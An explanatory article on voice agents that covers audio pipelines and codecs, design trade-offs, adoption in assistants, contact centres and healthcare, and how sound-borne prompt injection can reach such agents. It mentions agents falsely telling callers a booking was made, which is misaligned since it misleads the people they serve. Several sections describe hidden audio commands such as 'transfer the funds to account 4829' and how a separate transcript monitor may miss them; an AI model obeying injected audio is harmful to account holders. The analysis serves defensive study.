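# Voice agents in consumer assistants, contact centres, healthcare and finance, and how they can be attacked through sound

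## What is a voice agent, and what happens to speech before the model receives it?

A voice agent is an AI system that converses in speech and can take actions through connected software, such as looking up an order, booking an appointment or moving money between accounts during a call. Dictation software, by contrast, only produces a transcript. *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), defines the category similarly, as systems that receive speech, keep track of the conversation or task, select a response or an action, and produce speech or some other observable effect.

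Early telephone systems that recognised speech were a chain of separate parts, with a recogniser, a program that tracked the dialogue, a link to the company's records and a synthesiser. Large language models have since taken over the middle of that chain, so callers no longer have to stick to a menu. Some newer models take in sound directly, without a transcript. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced the release of GPT-Live-1 to outside developers. The voice model first appeared in ChatGPT, the company's consumer assistant.

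Speech passes through several conversions before any of these models receives it, and anything an attacker adds to the sound has to survive all of them.

### One request, from microphone to tool call

Suppose a customer opens her bank's app, taps the call button and says, "Move two hundred dollars from savings to checking." The phone's microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage many thousands of times a second. Each measurement is a sample. The default input format for GPT-Live, according to OpenAI, is 24,000 samples a second at 16 bits each, which comes to

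24,000 × 16 = 384,000 bits per second, or 384 kbps.

Five seconds of speech in that form take up 240,000 bytes. The app will normally shrink this with a codec, a method of compressing audio before sending it and decompressing it afterwards. Codecs for calls work on short slices of sound, often 20 milliseconds long. An uncompressed slice of that length takes up 960 bytes. Opus, the usual codec for internet calls, compresses it to 60 bytes when running at 24 kbps, a sixteenth of the original size.

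The slices cross the network in packets, and a few arrive late or not at all. A decoder at the receiving end rebuilds a waveform from what arrives and fills the gaps. Its output resembles what the microphone picked up but doesn't match it sample for sample.

The system then resamples the audio, because the decoder may deliver 48,000 samples a second, or 8,000, while the model expects one particular rate. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, convert everything to 16,000 samples a second for the models they study. Lowering the rate removes the highest frequencies, because a stream of samples can only represent frequencies below half its sampling rate. Raising it adds samples but no information, so a telephone call converted from 8,000 to 24,000 samples a second still has no real content above 4 kHz.

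If the customer had dialled the bank's phone number instead, the telephone company would have carried her voice to a SIP trunk, a service that connects phone calls to the internet. The trunk provider can then exchange call audio with OpenAI either directly or through a relay server run by the business. Telephone audio in the G.711 format can go through a relay to GPT-Live without conversion, but calls that the agent places require Opus. Caller details such as the originating number arrive with the audio, and OpenAI tells developers to treat them as untrusted and never as authorisation.

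The model now has the audio. In a cascaded system, which turns speech into text first, the remaining steps run in a fixed order that *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) sets out:

1. The speech recogniser finalises its transcript.
2. A language model reads the transcript and determines whether a tool is necessary, and which one.
3. The tool runs.
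4. The language model runs a second time to word the reply.
5. A synthesiser speaks it.

Step 2 produces the tool call, a structured request to other software. For the bank customer, it would contain the name of a transfer function and a few fields: amount 200, from savings, to checking. It would contain nothing of her voice, so the bank's ledger software would receive the same fields if a stranger had spoken the sentence, or if the model had derived it from a sound no listener would recognise as speech.

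### What a lossy codec keeps and what it throws away

A lossy codec saves bits by permanently discarding part of the sound, and a good one discards what people are least likely to miss. MP3 and AAC split each slice of audio into frequency bands and estimate which sounds a listener can hear. A loud tone masks a quieter one close to it in pitch, so the encoder can store the quieter one roughly or leave it out. Opus switches between a method that exploits the regularities of the human voice and one that works on frequency bands, and it drops high frequencies at low bitrates.

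Compression therefore removes changes to the part of a recording that the codec discards and preserves changes to the part it keeps, according to Roh and colleagues. Much of the research on hidden commands depends on this distinction.

G.711, the standard codec of telephone lines, is much cruder. It takes 8,000 samples a second and stores each in 8 bits:

8,000 × 8 = 64,000 bits per second, or 64 kbps.

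That is a sixth of the 384 kbps above. Two thirds of the samples are gone, which accounts for a factor of three, and halving the bits per sample accounts for the other two. The steps between its 256 possible values are narrow for quiet sounds and wide for loud ones, so that soft speech stays intelligible. It carries nothing above 4 kHz, where much of the hiss that distinguishes an "s" from an "f" lies. Below that limit G.711 does not hunt for masked sounds to remove. It rounds every sample and passes the result on. A 64 kbps telephone line can therefore sound worse than Opus at 24 kbps, which spends fewer bits and spends them more cleverly. (Real telephone networks do further things to a signal, a matter for measurement.)

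Neural codecs replace hand-designed rules with trained networks. EnCodec, Mimi and DAC recur in attack research. An encoder network turns each short slice of sound into a column of numbers, and the columns together form the latent representation. A quantiser then finds the nearest entry to each column in a learned table of typical columns, and repeats this on the remaining error, using another table each time. The codec needs to send only the positions of the chosen entries, and a decoder network rebuilds the sound from them.

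| Codec | Where a voice agent meets it | How it saves bits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Calls in browsers and apps; voice notes | Models the voice or the frequency bands; drops high frequencies at low bitrates |
| G.711 | Telephone lines; fallback for internet calls | Few samples, 8 bits each |
| AMR, AMR-WB | Mobile phone calls | Models the voice |
| MP3, AAC | Music, podcasts and other uploads | Drops or coarsens masked sounds |
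| Neural codecs | Inside some speech models; some compressed delivery | Learned tables of typical sounds |

The split in the table follows partly from standards. *WebRTC Audio* (Valin and Bran, 2016), the specification for calls made from web browsers, requires every compliant program to support both Opus and G.711. *WebRTC Audio Codecs for Interop* (Proust, 2016) covers the mobile codecs, which help a browser and a mobile phone connect without converting the audio between formats. Roh and colleagues note that messaging apps re-encode voice notes as Opus, that streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3, and that delivery bitrates range overall from about 16 to 192 kbps. One recording can easily pass through several of these codecs. A clip that a phone saved as AAC may be sent as an Opus voice note and then uploaded as an MP3, losing different parts of the signal each time.

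### Cascaded systems and audio language models

In a cascaded system, the speech recogniser passes only text to the language model. Tone of voice, hesitation and background speakers are mostly lost, but the operator gets a transcript it can inspect. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this chained design to companies that want to store the transcript, run policy checks before the language model responds, or hold back speech until the system has reached an approved answer. A bank, for example, could check whether the transcript justifies a tool call.

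An audio language model takes the sound itself as input. A language model computes on lists of numbers, one list for each word or fragment of a word, so sound has to be converted into that form. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues sort current models by how they do this conversion.

Some models represent speech as discrete tokens. A tokeniser computes features for each slice of sound and replaces them with the nearest entry in a fixed table, much as a neural codec does. Each entry is added to the language model's vocabulary as a new "word", so the model can process speech as a string of these words mixed in with text. Moshi, a conversational model, works directly on a codec's tokens, with one stream for the user's speech and one for its own. Because the tokeniser rounds to the nearest entry,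 a slight change in the sound either leaves a token unchanged or replaces it with a different one.

Other models use continuous features. An encoder turns each slice of audio into a list of numbers, and a small adapter network maps that list into the space the model uses for text. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of security risks by Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), gives SALMONN and Qwen-Audio as examples. Because the numbers aren't rounded to entries in a table at this stage, more acoustic detail gets through, and any small change in the sound slightly changes the model's input.

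A hybrid design feeds the model both tokens and continuous features to get the benefits of each. Tokens are compact and mainly capture what someone said, while continuous features retain how it sounded.

The usual argument for going direct is speed. People leave very short gaps between turns, most often under 200 milliseconds, and the delays of a cascade add up. Xu and colleagues report a theoretical delay of about 160 milliseconds for Moshi. Measurements of working systems are less flattering, and they disagree about how much the direct design gains:

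- *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports first sound after about 755 milliseconds from a carefully tuned cascade and about 702 from Qwen3-Omni, a direct model, a difference few callers would notice.
- *Conversation Coach* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing difficult workplace conversations, gives figures for the slowest one per cent of replies: 2.8 seconds for Amazon's Nova Sonic 2 against 7.6 for a cascade. The cascade also ran a different language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the architecture need not account for the whole gap.

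The most careful comparison of cascades with a direct speech model comes from a freight company. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recorded lines to two cascades and to GPT-Live, a direct model, in 77 calls each, and timed the replies from the listener's side. The median wait was 2.6 seconds for a cascade built with the Pipecat framework, 3.1 for one built with LiveKit and 2.4 for GPT-Live. The gap between Pipecat and GPT-Live is small enough to be chance, and on replies that needed no tool, Pipecat was quicker, at 1.8 seconds against 2.1. A tool call added about a second in every design. LiveKit was slower because its audio travelled to a cloud server and back, while Pipecat ran on the test machine. GPT-Live began to answer 0.8 seconds after the speaker finished,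 by its own timestamps, and most of the remaining wait was the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service. A direct model is therefore faster in principle, but network delay can cancel that advantage.

The designs differed more clearly in accuracy. All three systems transcribed ordinary words well, but the two cascades' transcripts contained about 13 errors for every hundred sums of money, while GPT-Live's contained about 3. Errors of this kind matter most to a bank. One speaker recorded all the lines in Spanish, in telephone format but not over a real telephone network, and both cascades used the same recogniser. The figures therefore describe these particular products better than the two designs in general.

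The direct design leaves developers without a reliable text to inspect. They can still ask for a transcript, but in OpenAI's single-model Realtime service a separate recogniser produces it, and OpenAI warns that it "should be treated as a rough guide" to what the model understood. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives a small example in which the transcript read "I had otoo accident" while the voice model correctly answered about an auto accident. That mismatch was harmless, but the same gap could hide an attack. If a bank scanned transcripts for suspicious instructions, it would be checking the output of a different model from the one that acts, so a sound that swayed the acting model but didn't affect the recogniser might never show up in the log.

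Some designs are in between. GPT-Live handles the conversation and passes reasoning and tool use to a second model, the backend. OpenAI explains that when a company runs its own backend, the message handing over a task does not contain the words of the request, so the company's software has to work out what the user wants from the running transcript. This restores a text stage that the company can inspect, but it also brings back transcription mistakes. Moshi produces text alongside its audio tokens, which gives some view of its workings, but Xu and colleagues caution that this does not make the whole path to an action visible.

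### Who can put sound in front of the model

The most obvious attacker is the caller, since anyone can phone a bank's voice agent and control all the sound on their end of the line. Roh and colleagues describe a call that sounds like a routine balance enquiry but carries a command meant to make the agent disclose a PIN or confirm a transfer. A job candidate could try something similar on an automated interviewer. A caller who manipulates the bank's agent can exploit its access to the bank's systems. Disguising the command is less important when no person is listening live, though staff may review the recording later.

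A user may ask an assistant to transcribe an interview, summarise an online video or identify a song from a recording that an attacker has already altered. Chen and colleagues call this user an unwitting delivery channel. The agent acts with the user's authority, on the user's accounts. The user is present and may hear the file, so the change has to pass for ordinary speech, music or room echo. Some agents, such as OpenClaw, which people run themselves and connect to WhatsApp or Slack, can fetch media from web pages and messages automatically.

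Audio can also reach a model through online meetings. Assistants that take notes or answer questions during calls, such as Zoom AI Companion and ChatGPT's Record Mode, receive audio from all participants. A guest can therefore send sound to the same model as the host without having access to the host's account.

The last possibility is a person, or a loudspeaker, in the same room as the device. Wang and colleagues stress this case for homes and cars, where picking up a voice does not establish whose it is, whether the speaker was addressing the agent, or whether that person has any right to give it instructions. A visitor can say a command aloud without any signal processing. A subtle alteration to the audio is harder to deliver this way, because the sound picks up echo and noise in the air before the microphone captures it and a codec compresses it. Roh and colleagues examine only sound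 that travels digitally from end to end.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and harmless sentences

Research on these attacks pursues two aims. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection gets a model to treat material supplied by an attacker as an instruction. Usage varies, and Chen and colleagues class jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user and controls the entire input. They call injection "indirect" when an outsider can alter only the data that the user hands over. This attacker cannot see or change the user's request, so the altered sound has to work whatever the user asks.

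The injection attacks that Roh and colleagues study also have a harder target than jailbreaks. A jailbreak succeeds once the model stops refusing, whatever words it uses, but these attacks must make the model output one chosen string, and a single wrong digit in a PIN counts as failure.

It is also a target that safety training was not designed to defend. Roh and colleagues give the example "transfer the funds to account 4829." A model has no reason to refuse this as text, and a bank's real customers routinely say such things. Whether it does harm depends on who said it, whose funds they are, and whether the model has a transfer tool. A successful injection produces only an odd reply if the model lacks the tool, but it can empty an account if the model has one. A test that checks only for offensive or dangerous text will miss the attack.

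Speech makes it harder for a model to tell data from instructions. A text application can put a document in a marked field, separate from the user's question, although models do not always treat the two differently. In a voice conversation, the request "summarise this voicemail" and the voicemail itself may arrive as one stream of sound, so the model has to infer where the request ends.

Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the moment when a system's guess about what someone said becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that other software may execute. A mistake before that point has no consequences. In the freight experiment, systems crossed the boundary by mistake with no attacker involved. Popoca Moran and colleagues had the simulated trucker murmur "ok" while the agent was still talking, as people do to show they are listening. In 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15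 LiveKit calls, the agent took this for acceptance and registered a deal, which is a tool call like any other. GPT-Live did not do this in any call. The counts are small, and both frameworks ran on default settings.

OpenAI advises developers to have their own software check permissions and any required confirmation before it runs a tool. A permission check examines the fields of the tool request, so it can block a transfer above a limit, whatever audio led to it. Confirmation is weaker if the agent asks for it aloud, because an attacker who controls the audio channel can supply both the spoken request and the "yes".

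## How widely are voice agents used in consumer assistants and contact centres?

By late 2026, voice agents had reached a mass audience through consumer assistants, some of which could use a person's email, buy things or operate home devices. Companies are also putting voice agents on customer-service lines, but there is much less evidence of how widely they are used there, and most of it comes from firms that sell or run the systems.

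### What the consumer assistants can reach

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three successive designs for ChatGPT's voice mode. The first was a cascaded system. The second, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound in a single model but waited for silence before answering, so it could start talking when a user paused to think. GPT-Live, the default since July 2026, listens while it speaks and chooses many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or call a tool. Go, Plus and Pro subscribers received GPT-Live-1, and free users received a smaller version.

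At launch, a spoken conversation could draw on web search, ChatGPT's memory of the user and uploaded files. OpenAI released an update on 23 September, according to *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (Hall, 2026). *ChatGPT Voice just learned three new tricks* (Ganjoo) reports that ChatGPT Voice can now use apps connected to the user's account, including email, calendar and Slack. Typed conversations already had connections of this kind. An attacker who gets ChatGPT Voice to accept a sound as the user's instruction might now reach the user's mailbox. How far the attacker gets would depend on what each connection permits and whether ChatGPT asks the user before it acts.

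Alexa+, Amazon's rebuilt assistant based on generative AI, centres on shopping and the home. Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, lists connections to Uber, OpenTable, Ticketmaster and Grubhub, so users can book a ride, reserve a restaurant table, buy a ticket or order a meal for delivery by voice. Hively also notes complaints about inconsistency and lag. Prime members pay nothing extra for Alexa+. In August 2026, Amazon made it free on Fire TV devices in the United States, with or without Prime, according to Shivam (2026), in *Amazon bundles free Alexa+ with Fire TV devices in select regions*.

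What Alexa+ can do varies by country. Amazon opened early access in Japan on 29 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *生成AI搭載「Alexa+」が日本上陸。プライム会員は追加料金なし、PCブラウザにも対応* (2026). Japanese customers can shop, manage their schedules and control appliances by voice. They will later be able to book restaurants through Tabelog, order meals from Uber Eats and Demae-can, and buy tickets from Ticket Pia. An attacker may therefore not be able to use every announced partner's service through a particular household's Alexa.

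In an example from Mynavi News, someone remarks that it has got hot, and Alexa+ adjusts the air conditioner. This is convenient, but the assistant could also treat a remark from a visitor or a television programme as a command. The potential harm grows with the equipment it controls. According to Amazon (2026), the latest Echo Dot speaker has a built-in hub that can connect to lights, thermostats and locks.

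Apple has moved more slowly. It announced a new Siri in 2024, postponed it in early 2025 and released it as Siri AI with iOS 27 in September 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul*. Siri AI can answer questions using a person's messages, emails and calendar, for instance by finding an address in a group chat. It is still in beta, and users have to switch it on, some of them after joining a waiting list. Features that run on Apple's servers have daily limits. At launch, Siri AI worked only in English. It was not available in China, or on iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch in the EU, according to Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI*.

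Many phones that run iOS 27 can't run the new Siri AI. iOS 27 works on iPhones as old as the iPhone 11, but Mint lists the iPhone 15 Pro as the oldest that supports Siri AI. International Business Times Australia gives a slightly different account, in which a middle tier of phones gets a baseline version. On either account, the number of iOS 27 installations overstates how many people can use Siri AI, and overstates actual use even more.

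Google's Gemini Live also holds continuous spoken conversations and can take in what the phone's camera or screen shows. Meta AI accepts spoken questions too. Many users of each assistant only type, so its total audience is a poor measure of how many people use its voice mode.

An assistant's reach also depends on which outside companies will work with it. Amazon has blocked ChatGPT and Meta's Muse shopping agent from scraping its site, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that he expects to work with outside agents eventually, but that Amazon's own assistant will be the main one customers use on its site.

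### What the user figures count

The large figures that companies publish for these products measure different things over different periods. The earliest figure in the table below comes from Amazon's second-quarter results (2025), and the Brazilian figure comes from Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026), which cites OpenAI.

| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
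|---|---|---|---|
| "Millions" | Mid-2025 | Customers with early access to Alexa+ | Amazon |
| More than 150 million | Each week, July 2026 | People who talk to ChatGPT with "features like Voice and Dictation" | OpenAI |
| Doubled | Year to October 2026 | Weekly users of ChatGPT Voice in Brazil | Exame |
| More than 400 million | Twelve months to October 2026 | Customers who used Alexa for Shopping | Modern Retail |
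| "Hundreds of millions" | October 2026 | Customers using "the new Alexa experiences" | Amazon |

OpenAI's figure of 150 million is an upper limit on how many people hold spoken conversations with ChatGPT each week, because it could include people who dictate messages but never use a voice agent. The actual number might be close to 150 million or far lower.

The Brazilian figure does cover spoken conversation alone, but it comes without a starting number, so it could describe a rise from one million to two million or from ten million to twenty million. Exame warns readers not to confuse it with another OpenAI claim, that Brazil is among the five largest markets for voice and dictation combined.

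Amazon's numbers are even harder to interpret. Alexa for Shopping, the assistant on Amazon's website and app, was called Rufus until May 2026, and shoppers can use it without speaking. The phrase "the new Alexa experiences" could include these shoppers, in which case a large part of Amazon's "hundreds of millions" may never have spoken to Alexa+. The counting periods also differ, since a person who asks one question in twelve months is counted among the 400 million, while OpenAI counts weekly users.

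Amazon says customers of the new Alexa talk to it two to three times more, and Jassy told investors that people who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more than people who don't. Some of these differences probably existed before the products did, because keen users are likely to try a new version first and heavy shoppers have more reason to open a shopping assistant.

The table does not show how many people have an assistant that can send a message, spend money or unlock a door. This would be the most useful number for judging risk.

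### Speech models for hire

A company can build its own voice agent without training a speech model. OpenAI has sold real-time speech to developers since 2024 through its Realtime API, and Google offers a rival, the Live API. The provider's model processes the user's speech and generates spoken replies, while the company writes the agent's instructions, connects the agent to its software and supplies the telephone line or app.

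OpenAI charges developers five cents a minute for GPT-Live-1. A six-minute call costs 30 cents in voice charges, and 100,000 such calls cost $30,000. The backend model costs extra. OpenAI suggests a model called Luna for high-volume tasks such as order updates, and GPT-6 Astra for complicated complaints. It also sells large companies a fuller package called Presence, whose agents use company systems, take approved actions and pass callers to staff when necessary.

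Because companies rent these models, agents with different names in different industries may share one voice model, and a sound that misleads the model could work against many of them. However, agents can run different versions of a model. According to Exame, ChatGPT began to receive GPT-Live-1.1 on 15 October, while developers had no date for it. Results from a test of ChatGPT's voice mode may therefore not apply to a telephone agent built on the earlier release.

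Speed is a major selling point. In older systems, a small program called a turn detector had to detect that the speaker had finished before the language model could start. Uberti and Malkani explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a detector cuts people off if it triggers too soon and makes the reply feel sluggish if it triggers too late. GPT-Live has no separate turn detector.

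Detecting that a caller has finished speaking can take up most of a voice agent's response time. *VISAGENT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average response time of 1.05 seconds over about 40 exchanges with a voice agent built by China Unicom, a Chinese telephone company. The system used 0.8 seconds of that to detect the end of the caller's speech. The remaining 0.25 seconds is slightly less than the 0.3 seconds the paper estimates for the speech model alone, so the numbers are approximate. Three rival products took between 2.2 and 2.5 seconds, but the researchers timed them from recordings and had no control over their hardware.

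Removing the detector doesn't remove network delay, which accounted for much of GPT-Live's wait in the freight company's test.

OpenAI also reports a gain of 30 percentage points over its earlier model, GPT-Realtime-2.1, on a benchmark of pauses, interruptions and turn-taking. It says GPT-Live-1, with Astra as the backend, ranks first on a set of spoken customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies. These are the seller's own measurements, which are useful for comparing models but don't measure how a service performs with real callers.

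### Contact centres: live services, trials and forecasts

A contact centre is the part of a company that handles customers' calls and messages. To judge a voice agent there, a manager needs to know how many calls it answers, how many callers get what they wanted, and how many end up speaking to staff.

The customer endorsements that OpenAI publishes mostly don't show how widely voice agents are used. Yelp, the review site, uses GPT-Live-1 in Yelp Host, a live service that answers calls about reservations and food orders. Yelp's chief technology officer, Alex Levy, reports "meaningful improvements in call handling rates" but doesn't give the rate before or after. Speak, which makes a language tutor, says the new model interrupted learners almost 80% less often than turn-based systems did. That result comes from early evaluations, and it concerns students rather than customers with a problem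 to solve. The co-founder of a company that handles patients' calls says switching to the model removed 23,000 lines of code, which mainly benefits the company's engineers.

Even when a seller publishes a success rate, its meaning depends on how success is defined. Contact centres often report "containment", the share of calls that end without a member of staff. Suppose 1,000 people ring. The agent transfers 300 of them, another 100 give up and hang up, and 600 reach the end of the conversation. Containment is 70%, because the 100 who hung up never reached a person, and sellers are likely to advertise this figure. But the agent has resolved at most 60% of the calls, or 54% if 60 of those 600 callers ring again about the same problem.

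China Unicom has a more ambitious deployment on 114, a public hotline that people call about matters such as transport, accommodation and local services. Callers used to work through recorded prompts and keypad menus before they reached an operator, but now they can say what they need. A speech model talks to the caller while a second component produces a transcript. A small classifier uses the transcript to pick the type of service, and a language model then chooses a suitable agent of that type. Outside companies may run some of these agents. China Unicom reviews each agent's security before listing it, but the agent's provider is responsible for carrying out the task.

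Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the routing with 100 requests and up to 319 agents. The two-step method chose correctly every time and took less than a second. When a language model chose from all 319 agents at once, it took eight to ten seconds and made one or two mistakes. A perfect score on 100 requests is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. The evaluation also covers only the choice of agent, so it doesn't show whether callers got what they asked for. The researchers did not test the system's memory of callers' preferences because they had too little interaction data, which suggests that the service was still new.

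*AI voice agents poised to revolutionise SA’s digital customer service* (Tredger, 2026) describes a slow rollout at 1Stream, a South African contact-centre supplier. In March 2026, 1Stream was limiting itself to proofs of concept (trials to find out whether a product can work at all) with five enterprises. Its chief executive, Bruce von Maltitz, said that making an agent available was quick, but connecting it to a customer's systems took time. An agent is most useful when these connections give it access to information such as a WhatsApp message the caller sent that morning, but they also make it worth attacking.

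Von Maltitz expects agents to take over routine work such as balance enquiries and identity checks. When the software is unsure what a caller wants, it asks again or transfers the call. He said agents were not currently replacing staff and local adoption was low, but he predicted a surge during 2026. His description of five trials is good evidence of low adoption, because a supplier has no obvious reason to understate its business, but his prediction is much weaker evidence because he would profit if it came true.

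Sellers and operators supplied nearly all of these results. OpenAI chose the quotations on its page, for example, and China Unicom's own researchers assessed its hotline. The results may be accurate, but companies that tried an agent and dropped it are unlikely to appear in them. A survey of randomly chosen companies would include such cases. Company filings also help, because misleading investors has legal consequences, but only if the company defines what it is counting. Independent tests such as the freight company's can measure speed and errors, but not adoption.

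What an agent reports can also differ from what it has done. Xu and colleagues argue that developers are connecting voice systems to tools faster than anyone is observing the results. They distinguish choosing a tool, running it and checking that the intended change took place. An agent can tell a caller "your table is booked" when the restaurant has no record of the booking, so a count of completed conversations doesn't show how many bookings were made.

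### Job interviews

Automated job interviews are a third use of voice agents. They are aimed at employers who fill many similar jobs, such as those in shops, warehouses or contact centres. The agent asks each applicant screening questions, and a recruiter receives the answers or a score.

One projection held that 80% of high-volume recruiting would begin with voice screening by 2026. Testing it would require a count of all high-volume recruiting and the share that began with a spoken exchange with software. That share would depend on definitions, since an applicant who fills in a form before the call has arguably begun with the form. A supplier's count of its interviews wouldn't be enough, because one million automated interviews would be 80% of 1.25 million applications but only 2% of 50 million. Without a count of the whole market, the projection isn't evidence of how many employers use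 voice screening.

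## What are voice agents trusted to do in healthcare and finance?

Hospitals and banks use voice agents for tasks ranging from reading out opening hours to moving a customer's money. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) proposes three tiers of risk for medical tasks. Scheduling and billing are low-risk, reminders and preventive outreach are moderate, and medical advice, triage and help with clinical decisions are high. The paper calls for randomised trials of agents that recommend treatment, and warns that a patient may take an agent's advice as final and stay at home with a life-threatening condition. Three companies it names, Hippocratic AI, Hyro and Orbita, were already selling agents in 2025 for tasks including symptom triage, without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

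### Booking appointments

The case for using voice agents is strongest in appointment booking, where callers would otherwise often wait in a long queue. WellSpan Health, which serves parts of Pennsylvania and Maryland, uses an agent called Ana to answer calls and book primary care appointments. Ana handles more than 160,000 calls a month, according to WellSpan Health's *WellSpan expands Hippocratic AI partnership to enhance operations and patient experience* (2026). These calls total more than 7,000 hours, or about two and a half minutes each.

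Researchers at Ana's supplier, Hippocratic AI, report that staff shortages used to limit WellSpan's call centres to covering half of its primary care practices, and that the centres now cover all of them (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026, *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*). They also report that Ana makes more than half of all phone bookings and that fewer than 3% of patients refuse to deal with it.

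The supplier, Hippocratic AI (2026), claims more than 180 million patient interactions in total, but it is unclear how many calls that represents. A few months earlier, Mukherjee and colleagues reported more than 115 million "interactions" and more than 10 million "real patient calls", which suggests that one call can contain many interactions.

In Britain, an agent called EMMA answers the phone for surgeries with about a million patients, according to NDTV's *Meet EMMA*. Many surgeries open their lines at 8 a.m., and patients who ring then can wait a long time and still find the day's appointments gone. Antena 3's *Peste un milion de pacienți ai medicilor de familie din UK* reports that at one Doncaster practice with 12,000 patients, four of the six staff spent a typical Monday just answering phones. Joan Downing, a 70-year-old patient there, used EMMA when her brother's legs were badly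 swollen. His doctor sent a paramedic in less than an hour, and the swelling proved to be a side effect of his medication.

Judith Butterfield, 71, had the opposite experience with EMMA at a surgery in South Yorkshire. A stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected one of her hands. The agent repeatedly failed to understand her and asked her not to use speakerphone, according to Digital Trends' *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. She eventually moved to another practice, and the surgery has since dropped EMMA. Healthwatch Rotherham, a patients' watchdog, has reported complaints from other people with speech impairments and people with regional accents. QuantumLoopAI, which makes EMMA, says callers can ask for a person at any time, but a patient the agent can't understand may not manage to ask.

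Neither story shows how common its outcome is. Average waiting times can fall while the service gets worse for a minority, so a surgery would need separate figures for patients with speech impairments or strong accents.

Voice agents can also help patients whom health services usually struggle to reach. Hippocratic AI's agent called English and Spanish speakers in their own language about colorectal cancer screening. Spanish speakers have historically had lower screening rates, but 18.2% of those called opted in to a home test, against 7.1% of the English speakers. Their odds of opting in were still about twice as high after adjustment for differences between the groups. However, the agent called both groups, so the study did not compare it with human callers. A Spanish-speaking nurse might have done as well or better, if one were available.

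Mukherjee and colleagues audited scheduling calls and found that voice agents falsely confirmed a booking in 0.49% of them. Software that checks the booking system during the call cut the rate to 0.13%, and a second check caught the remaining errors within minutes, so staff could call the patients back.

Booking can be riskier than the three tiers suggest. In 2.74% of the supplier's scheduling calls, the patient mentioned symptoms. One woman who rang about an appointment described several recent falls, a blow to the head, severe weakness and a painful hip. The agent transferred her to a member of staff. If it had just offered her the next free slot, it could have put her in danger even though the booking was correct.

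### Follow-up calls and clinical intake

*Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* reports strong evidence for calling patients who have recently left hospital. It discusses AI only as a future aid, so evidence that an agent can make these calls as well as a person has to come from other studies.

The most substantial trial result comes from *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, which randomly assigned heart patients to an AI-supported programme or a control group. In the AI group, 86.4% attended outpatient follow-up, compared with 72.6% of the control group. Adverse events were about equally common, with 14 in the AI group and 12 in the control group, and one patient died in each. The calls were only part of the programme, and only 49.5% of the 5,498 attempts connected, so the trial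 can't isolate their effect. The groups were also too small to detect a rare harm.

In *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025) tested AI calls to people who had left hospital with a heart rhythm disorder, assigning four patients to the calls for every one in the control group. The trial's main aim was to find out whether the calls were feasible. WellSpan plans to extend Ana to calls after discharge and check-ins for chronic disease, starting with patients who missed a scan.

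Many patients don't answer or complete calls from voice agents. WellSpan's agent tried to tell 11,000 women that their mammogram results were normal. It reached 45.6% of them and finished the conversation with 24.9%. In a trial of calls to prepare patients for a colonoscopy, 30.8% of the 1,627 who had opted in completed a full conversation. The average rating was 8.65 out of 10, but only 460 people gave a rating, and they probably don't include those who hung up early.

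Patients also tell an agent very little in words. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) studied follow-up calls to eye patients by an agent from Ufonia, which employs most of the researchers. About 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long. In two calls, patients gave the same answer, "Some of the time", but human listeners heard frustration in only one. Ufonia's agent is a cascaded system, so its language model receives the same text in both cases.

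The researchers then tested whether five audio language models could detect frustration. From the transcript alone, each model caught 3 or 4 of 39 one-word replies that listeners had labelled as frustrated. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 23 from the sound when instructed to pay attention to how the replies were spoken, but only 4 with a neutral instruction. Detecting frustration matters clinically because a frustrated patient may hang up before mentioning a symptom. The researchers picked calls that were likely to contain frustration, so their results don't show how often it occurs.

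There is less evidence on clinical intake, in which an agent asks for a patient's history and fills in a form. *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* reports that a system correctly identified 98% of the answers in phone questionnaires, but the test covered only 40 surveys from eight people. Hippocratic AI's figures come from far more calls. Its reviewers checked every form field in a random 2.5% of live calls in late 2025 and corrected between 0.1% and 0.2% of the fields. About one in 200 audited calls contained at least one error.

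In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians rated conversations without knowing which group each came from. They rated 93.7% of the visit-preparation sessions positively for medical safety, compared with 96.4% of the control sessions, a difference small enough to be chance. These ratings concern the content of a preparatory conversation, but an agent on the phone also has to recognise the patient's speech correctly.

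### Misheard drugs, numbers and answers

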